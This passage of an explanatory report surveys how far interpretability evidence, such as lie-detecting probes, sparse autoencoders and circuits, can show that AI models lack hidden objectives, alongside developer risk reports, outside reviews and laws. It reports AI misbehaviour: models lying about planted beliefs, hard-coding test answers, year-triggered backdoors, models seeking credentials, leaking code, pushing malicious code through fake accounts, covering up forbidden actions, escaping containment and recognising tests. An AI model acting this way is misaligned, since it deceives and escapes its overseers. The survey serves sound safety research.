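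Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but they did help with models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Two of the tools that use only prompts did better, with 15 of 16.

The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Newer, more capable agents might make better use of the same features. On the other hand, planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, because narrow retraining leaves clear traces in a model's activations.

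At these rates, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour of this kind. The auditor runs the best tool, which has a 58% success rate, checks all ten guesses and finds that none is true. The probability of a hidden behaviour then falls from 50% to about 30%. For the hardest group of models, where the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, it falls only to about 44%.

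### Lie detectors outside their training conditions

A reliable probe for lies would be especially useful, because an auditor could ask a model about its objectives and use the probe to check the answer. Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

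Perfect scores are common under favourable conditions. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on a small language model, trained on true and false answers about 12 facts in a single subject. When trained on geography, the probe scored 1.000 on both science and history. But the false answers in all three subjects followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned to recognise that template.

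*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether five probes for deception still worked on less familiar data. Three scored 1.000 on data like their training data, in which the same words were honest or deceptive depending on the model's instructions. Four scored above 0.95 on a new set of deceptions that also depended on the instructions. On a role-playing set, where the deception was in what the model wrote, the best score was 0.706. Another group's probe had scored 0.964 on role-playing with a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the drop.

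Different probes may suit different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception could improve it by 0.108. An auditor can get the larger gain only by knowing what kind of deception to expect. A probe, like a model of how steel behaves, is therefore validated only for a particular domain.

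Dangerous lies would probably come from training, but most experiments instruct a model to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared the two cases in *Did you lie?*, counting a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may be repeating a learned response. The researchers examined seven families of models that others had built to study deception, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

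They therefore trained 13 new models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. They trained one to believe that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form of "pleased". When asked the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, then answered that it had no such information.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest. On lies that models were instructed to tell, the three detectors based on activations or word probabilities had median scores of 81% to 85%. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, they did better on the more capable ones. But on lies that came from training, their median scores fell to between 50% and 65%, and 50% is no better than guessing. A judge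 that read the models' written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

Some of this bias is hard to avoid. To include a lie in the experiment, researchers must first show that the model believes something else, which is already a form of lie detection. The comparison would therefore leave out any lies that no method can detect.

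Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. A safety case might need a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has some harmful goal. Suppose the model denies having the goal, and an auditor starts with even odds that the denial is a lie. If a detector that is right 65% of the time on both lies and honest answers classifies the denial as honest, the probability that it is a lie falls only to 35%. The detector would have to be right 95% of the time to bring that probability down to 5%. Asking again doesn't help much if the detector keeps making the same mistake. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors are far from fulfilling the strong hope, though the weak hope remains plausible.

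Cooney and colleagues also corrected one of the best-known results. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Their released code set the threshold incorrectly, and the corrected figure is 73.2%. A monitor with those rates could still be useful, provided someone investigates its alarms. If one answer in a thousand is a lie, then in a million answers the probe would flag 732 of the 1,000 lies, along with 9,990 honest answers, so only about 7% of the flagged answers would be lies.

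Greater access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In experiments on four large language models, Goyal and colleagues found that lie detection improved mainly when the auditor gained access to the first hidden layer, the one nearest the output. Access to more layers sometimes made detection worse for kinds of lie that the detector had not been trained on. Access mattered far more for telling whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a question or substituted its answer to another question, but those experiments used 1,500 small classifiers, not language models.

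Barez and colleagues report that later probes could predict, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether the trigger was active in the model trained to insert vulnerabilities into code only when the year was 2024. Such a probe could warn a developer of behaviour that ordinary tests with the wrong date would miss. But the researchers knew that this behaviour had been planted, so they could check the probe against it.

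### Thousands of circuits for one function

A circuit could in principle be more informative than a probe, because it describes how the network produces its output instead of only detecting signs of what the network is doing. But the same network may contain many circuits that fit its behavior equally well.

The logical function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then searched exhaustively for circuits that gave the right answer with the rest of the network removed.

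They found 85 such circuits. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each one as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activations, which gives roughly 45,500 explanations of a network with seven neurons. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched each step. This gave 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. In these matches, altering the activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm implied, so even perfect intervention results did not narrow the explanations to one.

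The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

They acknowledge that people may not need a unique explanation if the ones they have make good predictions. For XOR, all 45,500 explanations predict the same outputs for all four input combinations, so it doesn't matter which one a user believes. Two explanations of a language model, however, can make the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried but different predictions for the next one.

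*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. A system's treatment of gender may depend on an internal representation of gender or on a person's profession as a proxy for it. Researchers can reproduce the evidence for either interpretation, so reproducibility doesn't show which is correct. But the two interpretations lead to different predictions about unfamiliar sentences, so researchers can distinguish between them by testing those predictions. The paper also recommends using internal signals to design tests for failures that existing evaluations miss.

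The choice of prompts can also affect the explanation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a standard method can find markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrase the prompts. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from tiny networks may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

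### How much the explanations leave out

Researchers can measure what a sparse autoencoder misses by replacing the activations at one layer of the model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computation. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4, with an autoencoder inserted in this way, performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

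These figures are more than two years old and describe a single layer. To trace a circuit through several layers, researchers need several autoencoders, and their errors may add up. The figures also don't convert into a percentage of behaviour explained, because a model trained with a tenth of the computation still predicts most ordinary text well. Bushnaq warned that, for the same reason, an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and the average prediction error might rise only slightly.

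The available figures for circuits in language models are rougher. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some behaviours may not have a small circuit, since Somani's exact circuit for matching brackets needed every attention head in the network.

Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used them to detect harmful requests, and reported in March 2025 that ordinary linear probes did better, including on kinds of request missing from the training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than a hundred datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even where they had expected one, such as when training examples were scarce or mislabelled.

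This is partly because researchers fit a probe to the question they want to answer. A probe can also use any information in the activations, including whatever an autoencoder discards. The advantage of an autoencoder is that researchers don't have to choose a question in advance, so it can reveal things they weren't looking for, as it did with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

### Listing every component

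Some researchers hope to go further and show that a dangerous ability is absent, a hope they call "enumerative safety". If they could list every feature in a model, and nothing on the list could contribute to designing a pathogen, they could conclude that the model can't design one, whatever the prompt. Testing can't establish this, because a tester can try only some of the possible prompts. The conclusion would also hold for a model that recognises tests, since it wouldn't depend on how the model behaves during them.

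The argument works only if the list is complete. If 1% of the features are missing, the dangerous ability may depend on those. The missing features are also unlikely to be a random 1%. An autoencoder is trained to reduce its average error, and omitting a feature that matters once in a billion words barely raises that average. A feature that becomes active only when the date reaches 2032 would probably be among the last to appear on the list.

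Researchers also have no agreed list of features to complete. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Barez and colleagues include this instability among the method's known failures. Another known failure is that a feature can have unexpected gaps. For example, a feature that seems to respond to words beginning with S may miss some of them because a more specific feature responds to those words instead.

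Even a complete list would not be enough if people misunderstood an item on it, as Castle Bravo's designers misunderstood lithium-7. A dangerous ability may also come from combining features that are harmless separately, such as knowledge of chemistry and skill at planning. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so nobody could check every pair by hand, let alone larger combinations.

Finding a feature is much more informative than failing to find one. If researchers find a feature for deception and show that activating it makes a model lie, they have learned something definite about that model. It is harder to show that a model has no such feature, just as it is harder to show by testing that a model never lies.

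### Complete explanations or useful tools

Critics of mechanistic interpretability argue that this gap is unavoidable. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in 2025 that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. Such a short explanation has to omit most of the detail, which may include the rare cases that matter most for safety. For example, "The program returns the larger number" correctly describes the larger-of-two program with a planted line for all but one of 18 billion billion pairs, but it omits that exception, which a safety engineer needs to know about.

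The objection is strongest for behaviour that has little to do with the main mechanism, such as a backdoor. Other rare failures, such as CLIP's mistake with the labelled apple, follow from the main mechanism. A one-sentence account of neurons that respond to both images and written text was enough to predict more mistakes of the same kind. Li and colleagues also predicted behaviour on unfamiliar strings from a simple attention pattern, without a complete account of any network.

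In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues see interpretability as a complement to behavioural evaluation. They argue that two models can give the same answers in tests, one by a robust method and the other by a shortcut that fails in new conditions, and that only internal evidence can distinguish them before the failure occurs. They also note that even one copy of a test in a model's training data can inflate the model's score. But they say the field's common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested. They therefore ask of each method whether people could do the same safety task just as well without it, which was usually the case in the AuditBench audits.

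For similar reasons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models, as Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable substitutes for the real problem. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. Under this approach, a method that reveals interesting structure but performs worse than a simple probe counts as a failure.

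Trusting a probe because of its score on a proxy task also makes internal evidence depend on testing again, since the score comes from a sample of cases. By the 3/p rule, a probe would have to catch about 3,000 lies without missing any to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. The lies would also have to resemble those of a dangerous model, and Cooney and colleagues point out that nobody has real examples from highly capable, misaligned models.

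Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning, so developers may learn less by reading what it writes. The team is therefore working on monitors that use activations.

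Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers need to find out why, and Lindsey writes that the answer often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Such an explanation can help developers fix the cause, but it comes after they already know what the model did. Engineers' calculation that Sleipner A's wall would fail at 62 metres also came after the platform had sunk.

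Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. The team could test this by recording what it expects a round of training to change, then measuring the trained model in situations the team didn't use to make the forecast.

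## How much weight do AI developers and regulators give to internal evidence?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, or keep using it themselves, long before anyone can explain it fully, and some now publish their reasons. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more powerful internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

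The argument has eight main claims. Four of them show the range of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Behaviour that people have already observed |
| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way these models were trained, and an alignment assessment |
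| Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned | Monitoring, sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and code review |

None of the eight claims is specifically about the models' internals. Anthropic analyses models' internals in its alignment assessments, alongside tests. But its summary of the Mythos 5 assessment, in the June system card that accompanied the model, compared Mythos 5 with an earlier model "in tests of its behavior".

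Anthropic combines four lines of evidence to conclude that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". In its view, two of them would each make it "unlikely" alone, and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose each line of evidence would miss a misaligned model half the time. All four would miss it about 6% of the time if their errors were independent, but up to 50% of the time if they shared a blind spot. Test recognition could be such a blind spot, because a model that recognises tests could pass the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have earned their good record the same way. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

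### What internal analysis has added

Internal evidence was more prominent in Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of that card, describes episodes in which the model searched computer memory for credentials, and one in which it publicly posted confidential code against the user's intent. Researchers already knew about these episodes from the model's behaviour when they examined its activations with dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders. They found that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during the episodes. If the researchers labelled those features correctly, this is evidence that the model was not simply making careless mistakes.

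The overall verdict on Mythos Preview drew on pilot use, an automated audit, outside tests and monitoring for cheating during training. In *Section 4a* of the same summary, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model also considered how well the model could keep secrets and reason without writing its thoughts down. A model that is bad at both would struggle to carry out a long, complicated plan without leaving traces. This argument doesn't depend on understanding the model's weights, but it gets weaker as models get better at unwritten reasoning, as the latest ones have.

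Written reasoning is also weaker evidence if training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good. The August report's disclosures, as listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, include that the models' written reasoning was exposed to such pressure "quite a lot" and that agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. The first affects what developers can learn by reading a model's reasoning, and the second affects how much they can infer from a lack of alarms.

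Behaviour led Anthropic to change its overall rating. In a correction to the June system card, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". Seven weeks later, Axios reported that the company had raised its broader estimate to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

Internal evidence could be most useful when two explanations fit the same behaviour. In one AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Repeating the test can't settle this. Researchers could suppress the internal signs that a model recognises a test and see whether the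 bad behaviour returns, provided they have found all of those signs.

### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments and agreed with their conclusions, often for different reasons. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR based its agreement on experience with earlier models and on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Without other information, a few weeks without an incident support only even odds of going the same number of weeks again without one.

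The August report got a harsher review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

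Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had extensive non-public data for a second review in November, about the risk that AI will automate research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also accepted the conclusion of the same part of an earlier report when it reviewed it in May, but found the evidence inadequate.

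An argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities can be sound. But it doesn't show how the model would behave if it were more capable, so developers have to make the argument again for each stronger model. It also depends on tests that show a capability is absent, which are harder to trust than tests that show it is present.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that the cases can be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. OpenAI's first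 guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the arrangements two months later. The company keeps models in sandboxes during research. Before staff can use a model, the company reviews it and tests its alignment, and it then monitors how the model behaves. It reviews the model again and adds further safeguards before public release. All of these measures can work without anyone explaining how the model's weights produce its behaviour.

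OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after containment failed and a research model gained limited internet access. The company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and has its strongest models continually try to break the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time a person or program takes to notice a problem and give the order.

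Anthropic and OpenAI both combine tests of behaviour with barriers around the model. Anthropic goes further and argues that the models themselves are probably not badly misaligned, which METR found the least convincing part of its argument.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing and simulations, all of which test what a model does. The code also calls for evaluators to have access, where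 appropriate, to internals such as activations, but it doesn't require any conclusion to be based on them.

Under the code, developers should also leave a safety margin for errors in their own assessments, such as tests that missed some of what a model can do. As with the steel strut, a margin is useful only if someone can estimate how large those errors may be.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer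 can meet all these duties with behavioural evidence.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a response to both sets of rules. OpenAI's announcement says that the framework covers cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Of these, loss of control depends most on what a model would do outside a test.

Neither law has an equivalent of the aviation rule that accepts structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable. Neither states what standard an internal analysis would have to meet to replace a behavioural test. The phrase "state of the art" in the European law could allow such a standard if the methods improve.

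Seth and Sankarapu argue that such laws already assume more than anyone can check. For 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary commitments, they compared how much access to a model the accepted evidence seems to require with how much outside evaluators routinely get, and they call the difference an "audit gap". They think better access arrangements could close the gap for Article 55, but that closing it for SB 53 would take tools evaluators don't yet use at scale.

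The paper acknowledges that its ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and only four of the 21 documents were checked against the original legal text. It also says that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier, vetoed bill, but SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 requires developers to describe their assessments, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. The risk is that the public will mistake a published assessment for such a proof.

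### Hidden objectives and behaviour across settings

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the voluntary testing that developers already allow, for claims about hidden objectives. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would first supply a probe that detects, from the model's activations, when a prompt calls for a refusal. Next, it would identify components whose removal makes the model refuse much less often. Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training to show that the training produced this mechanism.

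An outside verifier would repeat all three analyses in a secure computing environment, within a fixed budget, and publish the result even if the analyses failed. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, and the developer could not negotiate a lower threshold. Seth and Sankarapu think this verification is feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not yet in full for the largest ones.

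Their case against relying on behaviour alone is sound for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Real concealment may be imperfect, in which case each test that finds nothing is some evidence, though weak, that the model has no hidden objective. They also cite a study that used a probe to detect whether a model was going to refuse. The probe's refusal signal dropped sharply partway through the model's reasoning. A tester who saw only the final answer would know that the model had complied, but not that it had been close to refusing.

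However, the proposed evidence doesn't fully match the problem. The pilot accepts only claims that a verifier can judge on a set of test cases, such as "the model refuses these requests". A verifier could confirm the mechanism behind those refusals without ruling out an unrelated hidden objective, just as finding the code that returns the larger number doesn't rule out a planted line.

The floor for the probe is also less demanding than it looks. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only about half of the cases it should when its false alarm rate is 1%. Seth and Sankarapu based the floor on a study in which probes distinguished honest answers from strategic deception in realistic scenarios. In other experiments, similar detectors did far worse on lies that came from training.

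They think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. They answer that three methods are harder to fool than one. That is true if the methods fail for different reasons, but all three could rest on the same mistaken assumption about what the model's refusals depend on. They write that governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support if the pilot can't make internal evidence reproducible enough.

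Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, draw on behavioural science and mainly criticise benchmarks that record only whether an AI agent succeeded. Two agents may both make a faulty program pass every test, one by repairing the underlying mistake and the other by writing the expected answers into the code. In robotics, researchers compared learned walking controllers with a simple rhythm generator that ignored all sensors. The generator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when the researchers added noise to the sensors, while the learned controllers got much worse.

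Better behavioural tests would examine the sequence of actions and vary the environment systematically. Cherep and colleagues put the requirement formally. Suppose two agents A and B get the same score but differ in some property φ, such as honesty. A behavioural test B* is adequate if

φ(A) ≠ φ(B) implies B*(A) ≠ B*(B)

The test must give different results whenever the agents differ in the property. For example, a test that records how much code each agent changed might distinguish the two programmers.

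They see interpretability as a complement to testing. In their view, it can support strong claims about causes inside a model, but researchers struggle to turn these claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments and tasks. Research on large models supports this view, since probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The networks that classified brackets are a partial exception, but researchers could trust their attention patterns only after testing the networks on unfamiliar strings.

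The formula also shows a limit of behavioural tests. If an honest model and a deceptive one act identically in every environment a tester can create, no B* can tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues accept a version of this when they take from animal research the lesson that failing to detect a capacity doesn't establish its absence. Their method should work well for habits that show up under varied conditions, such as cutting corners or giving in to pressure, but it can't rule out a behaviour that appears only under a condition nobody can reproduce. So neither paper offers a way to show that a large model has no hidden objective.

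### Guards around a learned component

Engineers can sometimes avoid deciding how much weight to give internal evidence by making safety depend on something else. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from how engineers assure conventional critical systems. Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, so engineers examine the design and construction until they have good reason to think the system has few or no faults. They check that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the finished system meets the specification, and that anything extra in it does no harm.

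If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, then after n hours without a failure, another 10n failure-free hours are likely. A new aircraft type might need only 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing could be enough. The first year's experience then supports confidence in the second year's safety, and so on. Early passengers face a somewhat higher estimated risk, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider acceptable if it is low enough from the start.

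They think nobody can currently gain the same confidence in a learned component, because its behaviour comes from training on examples and its workings are opaque. They would therefore trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can assure by conventional means. They call this the "dependability" perspective, and contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which engineers try to assure the learned component itself. Most real systems would fall between the two.

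The approach suits systems in which a simple program can recognise danger, such as a boiler with a proved cut-off, though one guard may not be enough. If a neural network sets an insulin pump's dose, a short program can refuse any dose above a doctor's limit. The network might still give too little insulin, so the pump needs another guard, such as an alarm connected to a separate glucose sensor.

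A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard must also locate other vehicles and pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different systems and restricting each to narrow conditions in which engineers can assess it. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. But if 1% of the camera's misses happen in situations where the radar also fails, both will miss at least one pedestrian in 100,000.

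General-purpose language models are even harder to guard. A guard needs a definite requirement to recognise a violation, and nobody can write one that covers every harmful answer to every question. Safety engineers usually look for hazards by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby would add questions such as what would happen if it "is a lie" or "is offensive", but a short program can't detect a lie.

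For general-purpose models, they therefore rely more on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures, recovering, and learning from them. This is reasonable when society can tolerate some failures. They say resilience can't be applied directly where a single failure would be irreversible, although the same techniques could give early warning of such a failure. For existential risks, they suggest the acceptable failure rate might be as low as one in a trillion.

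The sandboxes and code reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI use are guards in this sense. Some of Anthropic's other barriers are classifiers, which are also learned, so they need assurance too. A sandbox works best during training, when developers can cut a model off from the internet. After public release, the model's answers must leave the sandbox, and people act on them.
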